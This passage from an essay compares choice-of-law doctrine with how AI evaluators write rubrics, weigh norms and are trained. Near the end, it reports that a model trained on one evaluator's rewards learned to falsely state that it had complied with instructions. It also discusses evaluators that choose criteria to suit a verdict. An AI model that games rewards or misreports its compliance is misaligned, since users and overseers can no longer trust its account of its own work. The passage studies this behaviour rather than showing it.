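Under Section 145, courts in tort cases look for the state with "the most significant relationship" to the event and the parties. They also consider four contacts: where the injury happened, where the conduct happened, where the parties live or do business, and where their relationship is centred. Neither section assigns weights to these considerations. Borchers points out that the factors often conflict, since the law that protects people's expectations may not be the easiest to apply.

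The long-standing guideline begins with a general balancing test, followed by much more definite default rules. Section 146, for instance, applies the law of the place of injury to personal injury claims unless another state has a more significant relationship to the issue.

Case-by-case choice was hard to predict even within one court. In 1965, two years after *Babcock*, the same court refused to apply New York law in another case between a New York passenger and a New York driver. In 1969 the court went back to applying New York law. The law professor Maurice Rosenberg joked that a New York lawyer with such a case needed a Ouija board more than a citation index.

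### Counting the decisions

Michael Solimine's *An Economic and Empirical Analysis of Choice of Law* (1989) and Patrick Borchers's *The Choice-of-Law Revolution* (1992) tested whether the new methods changed results. Both studies examined reported decisions to see whether the court had chosen its own state's law, whether the outcome favoured the plaintiff, and whether it favoured the local party. Borchers coded each answer as yes or no and compared the proportions under each approach.

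In Borchers's 1997 summary, courts that kept the First Restatement favoured forum law, local parties and recovery of damages fairly infrequently, while courts using any modern approach did so often. The modern approaches barely differed from one another. Their 95 percent confidence intervals (the ranges of true rates compatible with the data) overlapped on every measure, except that courts using the Second Restatement and courts using Leflar's method differed in how often they chose law that favoured recovery.

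Borchers called the Second Restatement's results otherwise "statistically identical" to those of the other modern approaches, which is somewhat too strong. Two rates can differ significantly even when their separate intervals overlap. Suppose, with invented figures, that courts chose forum law in 55 of 100 cases under one method and in 69 of 100 under another. The intervals run from about 45 to 65 percent and from about 60 to 78 percent, so they overlap. The interval for the difference between the rates is

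$$(0.69-0.55)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55\times0.45}{100}+\frac{0.69\times0.31}{100}}\approx0.14\pm0.13$$

and it excludes zero. The overlap shows that any differences between the modern methods were too small or too uncertain for this comparison to detect, not that there were none.

The similarity is still surprising because most of the Second Restatement's specific tort sections point towards the place of injury, so a court that followed them should have produced results close to the First Restatement's. Borchers inferred that courts were relying on the general sections, and in November 1996 checked this by searching a legal database for citations.

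| Part of the Second Restatement | Citations |
|---|---|
| Section 145, the general principle for torts | 610 |
| Section 146, personal injuries | 120 |
| All other specific tort sections together | 315 |
| Section 188, the general principle for contracts | 494 |
| All specific contract sections together | 385 |

A citation count can't show how often courts ignored a specific section that applied. Borchers thought this was common because the specific sections cover so many situations, and gave *Allstate v. Stolarz* (1993) as an example. In that case, New York's highest court had to decide which state's law governed an insurance claim. It relied on section 188 and never mentioned section 193, on casualty insurance, which includes an illustration of the same problem. The court reached the same answer as the illustration, apparently without knowing it existed.

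Borchers recommended that courts either follow the specific sections or explain why they depart from them, and that courts which routinely depart stop claiming to follow the Second Restatement. The same advice suits an evaluator whose standing guideline combines specific defaults with an instruction to "weigh all relevant considerations." That instruction can justify almost any verdict, so the guideline should require the evaluator to look for a matching default first.

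A developer can also test whether a guideline has any effect, and more cleanly than Borchers could, because courts under different approaches heard different cases. A developer can give one evaluator the same cases under two different guidelines and under none. If the verdicts hardly change, the evaluator is deciding on some other basis, even if it cites the guideline in its written reasons.

### Whether the pattern was bias

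A higher rate of forum law doesn't by itself show that judges favoured their own law. In lawsuits like *Babcock*, both parties live in the state where the court sits, and the crash happened elsewhere. An impartial judge who follows the place of injury will never apply forum law in these cases, while an equally impartial judge who follows the parties' shared home will always apply it. Some of the increase that Borchers and Solimine found could therefore come from the new norms.

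The possible biases are also hard to separate. In *Babcock*, the court applied New York law, which was both its own law and the law that let the plaintiff recover. The decision could therefore reflect a preference for the court's own law, a preference for plaintiffs, or neither. Separating these biases requires cases where they conflict, such as one where the court's own law would defeat the plaintiff.

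Published decisions are also a selected sample. Parties tend to settle when they can predict the outcome, so courts decide a disproportionate share of close cases. Suppose 1,000 disputes arise and 900 settle, 300 of them on the shared assumption that forum law applies. If courts choose forum law in 70 of the other 100, the published rate is 70 percent, but the rate for all disputes is 37 percent. Vague law probably also leaves more cases open to dispute, so published cases from a state that balances factors may differ in kind from those in a state with fixed rules. Borchers (2000) later accepted that other kinds of analysis might give more nuanced results.

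Plaintiffs also influence which cases a court hears, because they decide where to sue. *The Real Risk of Forum Shopping* argues that modern choice-of-law methods encourage them to shop among states, because courts tend to apply their own state's law. A court that attracts many plaintiffs because its state's law favours them will seem to favour plaintiffs even if its judges are neutral.

Klerman (2023) studied bias in choice of law using automobile accident cases decided between 1963 and 2018, with regression analysis to control for other factors. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Paper on Bias in Choice of Law*, the study also included what Klerman describes as the first experiment on choice of law. Klerman found some evidence that state courts, but not federal courts, favoured residents, and some evidence that both favoured plaintiffs. He found no evidence that courts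 favoured their own state's law.

In *Myth of Mess*, Whytock (2009) rejected the conventional view of how courts choose which law applies to disputes that cross national borders. On that view, legal doctrine has little influence on the choice, which mainly reflects a bias towards domestic law, domestic parties and plaintiffs.

The earlier studies are still good evidence that the move away from fixed rules changed who won, but weaker evidence of why. Klerman's result suggests that judges were not simply attached to their own law, although some sympathy for plaintiffs and local people probably did affect decisions. Similarly, an evaluator that picks "clarity" in most cases may be biased towards it, or clarity may be the most suitable norm for most of those cases. But the developer controls the sample, and can include easy cases of the kind that would never have reached a court.

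### The Third Restatement's partial return to rules

The American Law Institute is now writing a Third Restatement, with Kermit Roosevelt of the University of Pennsylvania as lead author. The Institute's *Tentative Draft No. 3, § 5.01* (2022) says that the Second Restatement's lead author had thought it premature to write firm rules for torts and contracts. Under the new draft, a court first decides which states' laws cover the facts and then, if those laws conflict, which has priority. *Tentative Draft No. 3, § 5.02* (2022) lets a court presume at the first step that another state's law has a broad scope when that state hasn't specified one, because the second step will usually make any error harmless.

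The tort rules settle many of these conflicts in advance. Symeonides (2023), in *The Torts Chapter of the Third Conflicts Restatement*, explains that they separate laws that regulate conduct, such as speed limits, from laws that allocate losses after an accident. When the conflicting laws allocate losses and the parties share a home state, that state's law applies. When a tort crosses a border, the victim can ask for the law of the state of injury if injury there was objectively foreseeable. Ontario's guest statute allocated a loss, so the draft's rules would produce the same result as *Babcock*.

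These rules depend partly on the content of the competing laws, whereas Beale's depended only on where events took place. They also give judges a new label. A court that wants a particular result might be tempted to call a law conduct-regulating when it is really about who pays, much as earlier courts stretched the word "procedural".

Scholars disagree about whether the draft Third Restatement goes far enough. In *Continuity and Change in the Draft Restatement (Third) of Conflict of Laws*, Brilmayer and Listwa object that the draft treats choice of law as statutory interpretation while blending the laws of all fifty states. No legislature enacted that blend, so the method has no statute to interpret. They want less theory and more plain rules. In *The Draft Restatement (Third) of Conflict of Laws*, Roosevelt and Jones reply that the draft's more determinate rules will make choice of law more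 predictable and coherent. After half a century of experience with the Second Restatement's balancing test, both sides want firmer rules than it gave.

The project is unfinished. The American Law Institute's *Annual Meeting Daily Update* (2026) records that on 18 May members approved a sixth draft, which covers trusts, contracts, agency and business organisations. An approved draft states the Institute's position until it publishes an official text, according to the Institute's project page. Courts have also been slow to adopt a common approach. Vázquez counted ten states that still followed the First Restatement in tort cases more than fifty years after *Babcock*.

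### A familiar norm in place of a home state

An AI evaluator may favour a norm because its training often rewarded that norm, even though it has no home state or local voters. It may also favour an author, such as itself or a model from the same developer, as a court might favour a local party. These two preferences can be as hard to separate as forum law and recovery were in *Babcock*. If the favoured model usually writes the clearest answer, an evaluator that chooses clarity may be favouring either the norm or the author. To tell which, the developer will need cases in which another model wrote the clearer answer.

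Researchers can tell which law is a court's own from where the court sits, but nobody knows in advance which norm is familiar to an AI evaluator. A pattern in the evaluator's choices is evidence of a familiar norm only if people who know the subject would have chosen differently.

A judge also has only a few laws to choose from. The New York court could apply New York law or Ontario law, both of which existed before the crash, but it couldn't write a third to suit Georgia Babcock. An evaluator that writes its own criteria can word one to support either answer. It can therefore choose a norm to get a particular result more easily than a judge can, as people sometimes pick hiring criteria to suit a candidate they already prefer.

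Another protection that courts have and most evaluators lack is open disagreement about which law applies. Jackson's lawyers could argue for Ontario law, and a dissenting judge could explain in print why the majority was wrong to reject it. When an evaluator leaves caution out of its criteria for a question about paracetamol, nobody argues for caution unless the developer has assigned a person or another model to do so.

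## Setting how and when the evaluator writes its criteria

An evaluator that reads the answers before writing its criteria can tailor the criteria to a favoured answer. A developer can prevent this by having it write the criteria first, but they may then miss whatever separates the answers. The developer must also choose between training a model to write criteria and giving an ordinary model a good guideline. Liu and colleagues trained a model, Jia and colleagues wrote a guideline, and both groups measured how much each part of their method contributed.

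### What the evaluator has read before it writes

A developer can tailor criteria to a case as soon as the question exists. HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical answers, uses rubrics that experts wrote for each conversation. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues class HealthBench's criteria as atomic, meaning each is a single yes-or-no point. In Rubrics as Rewards, another 2025 project, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write the criteria and turned them into training rewards. They gave the model the question and a reference answer, which stood in for an expert's guidance.

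For the paracetamol question, an expert might list four points: the daily maximum, the gap between doses, the effect of health conditions and the risk from other medicines. Answer A covers the first two and Answer B covers the last two, so they tie if the points have equal weight. An expert who has read only the question can't tailor the rubric to either answer, but the rubric may fail to distinguish between them.

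In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to write criteria from the question alone. Their system, ReVeR, uses the same rubric for every answer to a question and judges each answer separately.

Other recent systems show the model sample answers before it writes its criteria. The prompt in *MatrixReward* (2026) supplies four samples in order of quality and asks for three to five criteria for judging future answers. *QUBRIC* (2026) contrasts a stronger sample with a weaker one. *OpenRubrics* contrasts an answer that people preferred with one they rejected, and discards rubrics that don't reproduce the preference. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) includes prompts for writing criteria with and without a sample.

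Liu and Wang object that criteria drawn from samples can overlook a requirement that every sample meets or every sample misses. Neither A nor B tells the user what to do after taking too many tablets, so comparing them would never produce a criterion that requires this advice. *QUBRIC* partly addresses this problem by treating content that both samples share as essential, but a mistake that both samples make could then become a requirement.

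An evaluator can also write its criteria after reading the answers it will judge. DeepSeek-GRM, a model that Liu and colleagues trained, and Jia and colleagues' Open Rubric System (OpenRS) both do this. In *EnGRICH* (2026), a model reads both answers, but not the human preference, and writes up to five points that each name one of the answers. A point such as "Response B omits the daily maximum" is closer to a finding about B than to a norm, and nobody could use it to judge a third answer.

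| What the writer of the criteria has read | Examples |
|---|---|
| The question | HealthBench, Liu and Wang |
| The question and a reference answer | Rubrics as Rewards |
| The question and ranked sample answers | *MatrixReward*, *QUBRIC* |
| The question and the answers to be judged | Liu and colleagues, Jia and colleagues, *EnGRICH* |
| The question, two answers and the human preference | *OpenRubrics*, when making training data |

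### How DeepSeek-GRM learned to write principles

DeepSeek-GRM's main version has 27 billion parameters. For each case it goes through three steps:

1. It reads the question and the answers, and writes principles for judging them.
2. It writes a critique that applies the principles to each answer.
3. It gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

Before training the model, Liu and colleagues tested whether principles help. GPT-4o wrote principles and scores four times for each case, and the team kept the principles that led it to score the right answer highest. They then measured the accuracy of GPT-4o and a weaker model, Gemma-2-27B, when each used these filtered principles, wrote its own, or used none. The test cases came from Chat Hard, a set of difficult pairs in the RewardBench benchmark, and from IFEval pairs, which test whether an answer follows instructions.

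| Model | Principles | Chat Hard (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

GPT-4o gained nothing from writing its own principles. Gemma gained almost five points on Chat Hard but nothing on IFEval, so the step can sometimes help an untrained model. The filtered principles helped both models on both sets, but the filter requires the right answer, so nobody can apply it to a new case. Liu and colleagues used training to try to get the same benefit without the filter.

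The team began by collecting examples for the model to imitate. An existing DeepSeek model judged each case three times. The team discarded any output that picked the wrong answer, and dropped a case as too easy if all three outputs were right. Because the model rarely got the hardest cases right, the team also produced outputs with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. The critiques in these outputs sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. A model that already knows the verdict has less need to work through the answers. Still, leaving out the hinted examples lowered the fine-tuned model's overall score from 68.8 to 68.0.

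Reinforcement learning followed. The model wrote principles, a critique and scores for a case, and earned a reward of

$$r=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the best answer got the highest score}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with a tie for the highest score counting as wrong. (For a case with a single answer, the score had to equal the correct one.) The team also penalised the model for drifting far from its starting point. When the penalty was too weak, the model tended to collapse on some kinds of case and became biased towards others.

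The finished model averaged 69.9 over four sets of benchmark results, up from 68.8 after fine-tuning alone. It averaged 67.5 without the step of writing principles.

This drop alone doesn't show that the principles were good norms, because a model may judge better simply by writing more before scoring. In a more informative test, the team gave GPT-4o the principles that DeepSeek-GRM had written. GPT-4o's accuracy on Chat Hard was 78.1 percent with those principles, compared with 75.9 percent with its own. It used principles both times, so their content probably made the difference. The gain is small and comes from one set of cases, although there was a similar gain on IFEval, from 55.6 to 58.3.

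### Voting over several sets of principles

DeepSeek-GRM can write different principles each time it judges the same case. Liu and colleagues use this variation by running the model many times, shuffling the order of the answers and adding up the scores. Four runs on the paracetamol answers might go like this, with invented scores:

| Run | Principles the evaluator wrote | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
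| 1 | Accuracy, clarity | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | Referral to a professional | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | Accuracy, caution | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | Caution | 5 | 7 |
| Total | | 24 | 26 |

B wins because some form of caution came up in three of the four runs. The procedure resembles the random draw in Constitutional AI, except that the odds of each principle coming up depend on the model's tendencies instead of the developer's list. A developer can estimate those odds by running the same case many times and counting how often each principle appears.

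Liu and colleagues then added a second model, which they call a meta reward model, to filter the runs. It reads the principles and critique from each run and estimates whether that run's verdict is correct. By default, only the half of the runs it rates highest count. If the filter kept runs 1 and 3 in the example, A would win by 15 to 11. This would in effect put accuracy ahead of caution, although nobody gave the filter an instruction about either.

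The filter learned from the same kind of human labels as the evaluator. If the labelers usually preferred blunt figures, the filter will tend to discard cautious runs. A developer who uses such a filter should keep the runs it rejects and check which principles they contain.

A single run with random sampling scored 67.9 on average. Voting over 32 runs raised this to 71.0, and adding the filter raised it to 72.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that voting works because a larger set of principles covers more of the perspectives people judge from. Their results support this only weakly, because voting also helped the version that wrote no principles. Compared with a single run without random sampling, eight votes added 0.5 points for that version and 0.7 for the full model. Liu and Wang also got a large gain from repetition while keeping one rubric per question. Judging every answer five times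 raised their evaluator's average from 68.1 to 73.5. Much of the benefit of voting may therefore come from averaging out mistakes in applying the norms.

### What happens when training rewards only the verdict

DeepSeek-GRM's reward depends on the final scores, not on the principles. Suppose the human label favours answer A. One run scores A higher because its figures are correct, and another because it is shorter. Both earn +1, so training doesn't favour accuracy over brevity as long as brevity keeps predicting the label.

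Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, measured this effect in an evaluator of their own. It lists the differences between two answers, marks each difference as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into criteria, and then judges. They first fine-tuned it on worked examples and then continued with reinforcement learning under different rewards. One version earned a reward for a correct verdict alone. The full version multiplied that reward by a score for how well the stated differences and criteria matched a reference list of the evidence that should decide the case:

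$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times R_{\text{evidence}}$$

A wrong verdict therefore received no credit, and a correct one received little if the reasons for it were wrong. The team tested the evaluators on pairs on which human annotators had agreed, with reference evidence from another model, Qwen3.7-Max.

| Training | Correct verdicts (%) | Reference evidence found (%) | Correct verdicts without that evidence (%) |
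|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 74.5 | 68.3 | 10.8 |
| Then reward for the verdict | 75.1 | 54.1 | 22.5 |
| Then reward for verdict and evidence | 77.7 | 79.6 | 4.6 |

Rewarding the evaluator only for its verdict made it very slightly more accurate but doubled the rate at which it reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, a problem that would not show up in accuracy alone.

The full version's results should be discounted somewhat, because training rewarded it for matching lists much like the ones in the test. That objection doesn't apply to the version rewarded only for its verdicts. That version might have found good evidence that the reference lists left out, but it more likely relied on shortcuts, because its accuracy on RM-Bench, which penalises evaluators for being swayed by style, fell from 73.5 to 71.8 percent.

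Liu and Wang found a similar effect in a model that writes criteria without seeing the answers. After fine-tuning the model, they trained it further by rewarding it whenever its rubric led a fixed judge to prefer the right answer. Average accuracy rose from 68.1 to 69.1 percent, but the model's criteria matched expert-written rubrics for the same questions less closely. They measured the match with F1, which combines the share of expert criteria that the model included with the share of the model's criteria that the experts also included. F1 fell from 32.1 to 27.0 for chat questions and from 46.3 to 38.1 for instruction-following questions.

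This happened because a rubric earned no reward if both answers got the same score, and yes-or-no requirements produce more ties than graded qualities do. The model therefore wrote fewer requirements and more graded principles. Its rubrics lost some explicit demands, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and gained general ones, such as accuracy. For the paracetamol question, this kind of training would push a rubric from "states the daily maximum" towards "is accurate and helpful".

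*GenRubric* (2026) rewards the criteria themselves during training. The reward is higher when the criteria together cover what the question requires, give different scores to different answers, and don't duplicate one another. This removes some bad habits, but how well a criterion separates answers doesn't show whether it is a good norm. If every sampled answer states the correct maximum dose, a criterion requiring that dose gives them all the same score, but it still matters because a later answer with the wrong figure could hurt someone.

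Chen and colleagues' reference lists also depend on an earlier choice of norms. In *RightDiff*, a difference counts as material if it substantively affects factual correctness, valid reasoning or compliance with an explicit instruction. A strict reading would exclude Answer A's silence about cold remedies, because the silence isn't a false statement, a bad inference or a breach of the user's request. It would therefore exclude caution as a norm too. Rewarding the right evidence moves the choice of norms to whoever defines that evidence, but a developer can at least read the definition and change it.

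### How OpenRS writes criteria for one pair

Jia and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, left the judging model untrained and put their effort into a standing guideline. The guideline lists general qualities, such as accuracy, meeting the user's needs and empathy, and a prompt sets out how to turn them into criteria. Using both, the model:

1. analyses the question and the user's intent
2. names "redlines", meaning failures of safety, fact or instruction-following that no answer may commit
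3. lists one to five decisive differences between the two answers
4. writes criteria for that pair, with the differences as its main reference
5. compares the answers on each criterion, from −2 if A is much worse to 2 if A is much better

Ordinary code outside the model then combines the results. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ and score $v_k$, the verdict on the pair is the weighted average

$$s_{AB}=\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

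and a positive result favours A. The system judges each pair in both orders, and records "Same" if the winner changes when the answers swap places.

For the paracetamol answers, the evaluator might notice that only A gives figures, that only B raises health and other medicines, and that A is easier to act on. Suppose it writes these criteria, with invented weights and scores:

| Criterion | Weight | Score |
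|---|---|---|
| Gives correct, specific figures | 3 | 2 |
| Warns about health conditions and other medicines | 3 | −2 |
| Tells the reader what to do | 2 | 1 |

The verdict is

$$s_{AB}=\frac{3(2)+3(-2)+2(1)}{3+3+2}=\frac{2}{8}=0.25$$

so A wins narrowly. If the warning had a weight of 4, the answers would tie, and at 5 B would win with −0.2.

The evaluator can also reverse the result without changing any weight. If it splits the warning into one criterion about liver disease and another about cold remedies, each with weight 3 and score −2, the total becomes −4 out of 11 and B wins. Caution would then count twice, like the principle that appeared twice on Constitutional AI's list. *GenRubric* guards against this by treating two criteria as redundant if they give the same results on every sampled answer.

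A label can matter more than any of these weights. The prompt that Jia and colleagues published, in simplified form, has the model mark each difference as veto, core, important or highlight. When one answer breaches a veto criterion and the other doesn't, the model must give a score of 100 or −100, far outside the range in the formula. If the evaluator decides that A's silence about other medicines crosses a safety redline, the verdict becomes

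$$s_{AB}=\frac{3(2)+3(-100)+2(1)}{8}=-36.5$$

and no realistic set of other criteria could save A. The case then turns on whether the evaluator calls the omission "veto" or "core", much as *Grant v. McAuliffe* turned on whether the survival of a claim was procedure. Liu and Wang's evaluator has a similar feature. It ranks answers by how many "hard rules" they satisfy and uses graded principles only to separate answers that satisfy the same number. A developer who audits either system should start with these labels.

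Keeping the arithmetic outside the model makes such checks possible. The auditor has every weight and score, so they can recompute the verdict and calculate how much a weight would have to change to alter the verdict. The record doesn't show whether the model preferred B first and chose the weights afterwards. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a model may form a preference as soon as it can see both answers, and that their method reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A later section covers tests for whether an evaluator picked its criteria to fit its verdict.

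### Accuracy and the timing of criteria

Jia and colleagues tested the timing directly by changing one part of OpenRS at a time, with the same judging model throughout. They report accuracy on the benchmarks RewardBench v2, which covers facts, mathematics, safety and instruction-following, and the Chinese part of PPE, which draws on the votes of real chatbot users in more than 40 categories.

| How the evaluator writes its criteria | RewardBench v2 (%) | PPE Chinese (%) |
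|---|---|---|
| From the question alone | 86.2 | 75.5 |
| With both answers visible, but no list of differences | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| With both answers and a list of differences (full method) | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| Full method with the first draft of the guideline | 85.4 | 74.6 |

Seeing the answers accounts for 2.7 of the 4.5 points of improvement on RewardBench v2 and 5.1 of the 6.8 on PPE. The benefit is larger on PPE, where users vote on everything from creative writing to financial advice and it is harder to guess in advance which quality will matter.

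Listing the differences first added another 1.8 and 1.7 points, but the evidence for this step is weaker. The Chinese set has about 1,200 pairs, so an accuracy near 80 percent has a margin of error of about 2.2 points either way. A direct comparison could detect a smaller difference because each version judged the same pairs, but 1.7 points is still a modest gain.

The quality of the guideline mattered at least as much as the timing. Experts wrote the first draft, a second model proposed additions, deletions and changes, and the team kept the versions that most often matched human labels on about 2,000 separate pairs. For PPE, people also examined the evaluator's mistakes and adapted the guideline to the kinds of question in that set. With the first draft instead of the refined guideline, the evaluator was slightly less accurate than when it wrote criteria from the question alone. A developer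 with a weak guideline should therefore improve it before having the evaluator tailor criteria to each pair.

The refinement may also have favored the full method in this comparison. The search probably tested each draft of the guideline with that method, so it would have selected wording that suits an evaluator that sees both answers. A guideline refined for writing criteria from the question alone might close part of the gap.

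Liu and Wang's results seem to point the other way. Their question-only system averaged 68.1 percent over eleven tests, while Rubric-ARM, the best rival rubric system in their comparison, averaged 66.3. Rubric-ARM learned to write criteria from contrasts between answers, and its judge compares two answers side by side. But the two systems also differ in how their judges check answers. In one case, the user asked for a reply containing the letter p at least 15 times, and both systems wrote that criterion. Liu and Wang's judge can run small programs, so it counted 16 in one answer and 13 in the other and chose correctly every time. Rubric-ARM's judge could only read the answers, and it chose wrongly every time. When a criterion is mechanical, how well the evaluator can check it may matter more than when it wrote it.

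Liu and Wang's criteria were also closer to expert rubrics than Rubric-ARM's were. But the experts wrote their rubrics from the question alone, so the comparison favours a system that does the same. It can't show whether experts who had read the answers would have chosen different criteria.

### Agreement with people is not proof of the right norm

OpenRS's accuracy figures measure how often the evaluator chose the answer that a benchmark labels as better. A match counts as a success even if a voter preferred the answer because it was short and the evaluator preferred it because its figures were correct. The rise from 86.2 to 90.7 percent means that criteria written later predict the labels better, which may be because they capture what matters in the case or what tends to sway voters.

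A more practical test is to train another model with the verdicts. Jia and colleagues trained one model with a conventional reward model and another with OpenRS. The OpenRS version averaged 71.3 on five public benchmarks, compared with 68.4 for the other. Most of the difference came from JudgeMark-v2, where the OpenRS version scored 54.4 and the other scored 43.8. The OpenRS version did slightly worse on EQ-Bench. The comparison also used only one starting model, so the evidence is encouraging but limited.

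An accurate evaluator can still be a flawed training reward. Rubric-ARM was the most accurate of the rival rubric systems in Liu and Wang's tests. When they used it as a reward in reinforcement learning, the trained model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of general preference, rose from 52.9 to 62.0, but its rate of following every instruction in a prompt fell from 72.1 to 63.4 percent. The model had learned to state that it had complied, which it did explicitly in 56 of its 541 answers on the instruction test, compared with one before training. A developer who plans to train on an evaluator's verdicts should run a small training experiment and read the resulting answers before relying on benchmark accuracy.

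### Rankings from criteria that change with each pair

Writing criteria separately for each pair of answers creates another problem when there are more than two answers. Suppose answer C sets out the paracetamol doses as a simple timetable but contains no warnings. The evaluator might prefer A to B because it treats accuracy as decisive, B to C because it treats caution as decisive, and C to A because of the timetable. Each verdict is defensible under its own criteria, but together they form a cycle, so no answer ranks first.

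This can't happen if the evaluator scores each answer separately under one rubric, because the totals always produce an order. The agreement figures for OpenRS don't show how often it happens when the evaluator writes criteria for each pair. RewardBench v2 measures whether the best answer beats each of the others, not how the others rank among themselves. In the SAGE tests, which a later section describes, evaluators became more consistent when they kept to a locked rubric.

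In training, OpenRS avoids circular results by choosing one answer at random as an anchor and comparing all the others with it. The scores always give an order, but they may not measure the same thing. If B is the anchor, A might score 0.8 under criteria about figures, and C might score 0.5 under criteria about layout. Training would treat A as better than C even though the evaluator never compared them and used different norms for each. A developer can check the order by comparing a sample of such pairs directly, or by changing the anchor and seeing whether the order stays the same.

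Using one rubric per question would remove the problem but reduce accuracy somewhat. Jia and colleagues tried a version of OpenRS that scores answers separately. It reached 86.1 percent on RewardBench v2 and 76.2 on PPE, about the same as writing criteria from the question alone. It lost only 1.9 points on RM-Bench and 0.7 on JudgeBench. Those two benchmarks contain more questions with checkable answers, so a developer who mostly has such questions loses little accuracy by keeping one rubric.

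### Choosing when to write the criteria

Some evaluators judge a single item instead of comparing two. For example, they decide whether a post stays up or whether an agent may take its next step. These evaluators can write their criteria from the circumstances before they see the item, or they can write them afterwards. Only writing them beforehand rules out criteria tailored to the item, so it is the better default when a person will bear the consequences.

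Writing criteria before seeing the answers also saves computation when there are many answers to compare. For 16 answers to one question, an evaluator that writes its rubric from the question needs only one. If it instead compares 15 of the answers with the remaining one as an anchor, each in both orders, it writes 30 sets of criteria. Scoring answers took 45 percent of the time in Jia and colleagues' main training run, with 128 processors devoted to the judge. One way Liu and colleagues suggest to make DeepSeek-GRM more efficient is to generate principles in advance and store them. A reviewer can also read stored principles before any verdict depends on them.

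Late criteria are most useful when it is hard to tell from the question what will separate the answers, as with much creative writing. A developer can keep some protection in these cases by separating the steps. OpenRS has its model name the redlines before comparing the answers, but the published prompt contains both answers, so the model can read them first. *RightDiff* separates the steps more strictly when it produces training examples. The model that writes the criteria gets the question and the list of differences, but not the full answers. The list includes quotations from both answers, so the separation is still only partial.

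A developer could have the evaluator write the redlines in a separate call that contains only the question, and reuse them for every answer. For the paracetamol question, one redline might reject any answer that recommends more than eight tablets in 24 hours to a healthy adult. The evaluator would have set that limit before seeing an answer with an argument for nine. Answers A and B both pass, so the evaluator would still decide between accuracy and caution using criteria it writes with both answers in view.

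## Deciding what happens when norms conflict

In *The Model of Rules*, Dworkin argued that a rule settles the result of any case it applies to. A principle, by contrast, has a "dimension of weight". It counts in favour of a result, but it can be outweighed by another principle in one case and remain valid for the next. Most of an evaluator's norms are principles in this sense, so a list of norms doesn't determine what it should do when two of them conflict. The developer can rank the norms, give them weights, write exceptions into them, or leave the evaluator to balance them case by case.

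### Ranking the norms

Legal systems settle many conflicts by ranking the sources of law. He et al. give the example of the US Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above conflicting state law. According to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), treaties and constitutional law prevail over ordinary statutes and decrees within a single country. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) summarises the jurist Hans Kelsen's picture of this order as a series of steps, in which each norm gets its validity from a higher one.

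Lawyers have two more maxims, that a specific law beats a general one and that a later law beats an earlier one. The maxims can also conflict with each other. *XAI-LAW* (2026), which describes a program that models Italian court decisions, cites a 2022 ruling from a court in Bari that neck pain is just pain, not a medical condition. An earlier judgment from a higher court contradicts it. Because the maxims about date and rank favor different rulings, the program only flags a contradiction.

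AI developers rank instructions in much the same way. Some of the prompts in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tell a model to rank system instructions above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's. This ranking lets an evaluator ignore a user who asks for lenient marking. It doesn't help when accuracy conflicts with caution, because both norms come from the same developer.

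A developer can instead rank norms by importance. If caution comes first, the evaluator compares the answers on caution and looks at accuracy only to break a tie. This is easy to check, but it lets the smallest difference in caution override any difference in accuracy. An answer with five warnings and the wrong dose would beat one with four warnings and the right dose. Strict ranking therefore works best when the top norm is one that an answer either meets or breaks, such as the eight-tablet limit. Most answers will meet it, and the evaluator can then compare them on the lower-ranked norms.

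### Giving the norms weights

Weights let a large advantage on one norm make up for a small disadvantage on another. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes several ways to set them. Experts can choose the weights, which is expensive, or a model can assign them directly. A model can also compare the criteria in pairs, and a program can calculate weights from those comparisons. This last method exposes inconsistency. For example, if the model rates accuracy twice as important as caution, and caution three times as important as clarity, it should rate accuracy six times as important as clarity.

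Rubric-based evaluators typically give every criterion the same weight, according to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026). Equally weighted criteria can still have unequal influence because, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) explains, an evaluator may separate good answers from bad ones by a wider margin on some criteria than on others. If its accuracy scores run from 6 to 7 and its caution scores from 2 to 9, the caution scores will determine nearly every verdict. A developer needs to look at the spread of the scores as well as the weights.

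A weighted sum also lets an answer make up for a serious failure with easy points. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions with a weighted sum of criteria as the reward. Its score on HealthBench's case-specific rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that doctors had written, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

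The researchers then grouped the same criteria so that an answer earned a group's points only by meeting every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss. Their full method also gives each group a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. It scored 35.0 on the rubrics and 36.8 on the doctors' criteria, much better than the plain sum but still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

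*V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models on questions about images, has a broader veto, in which one confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the final answer and for every positive criterion. A veto like this makes sense for a dangerous dose but would be excessive for a missing reminder about cold remedies.

### Writing exceptions into the norms

A developer who knows where two norms conflict can write the solution into one of them. For example, a norm about doses could be written as "State the daily maximum, but if the user has already exceeded it, first tell them to get emergency help."

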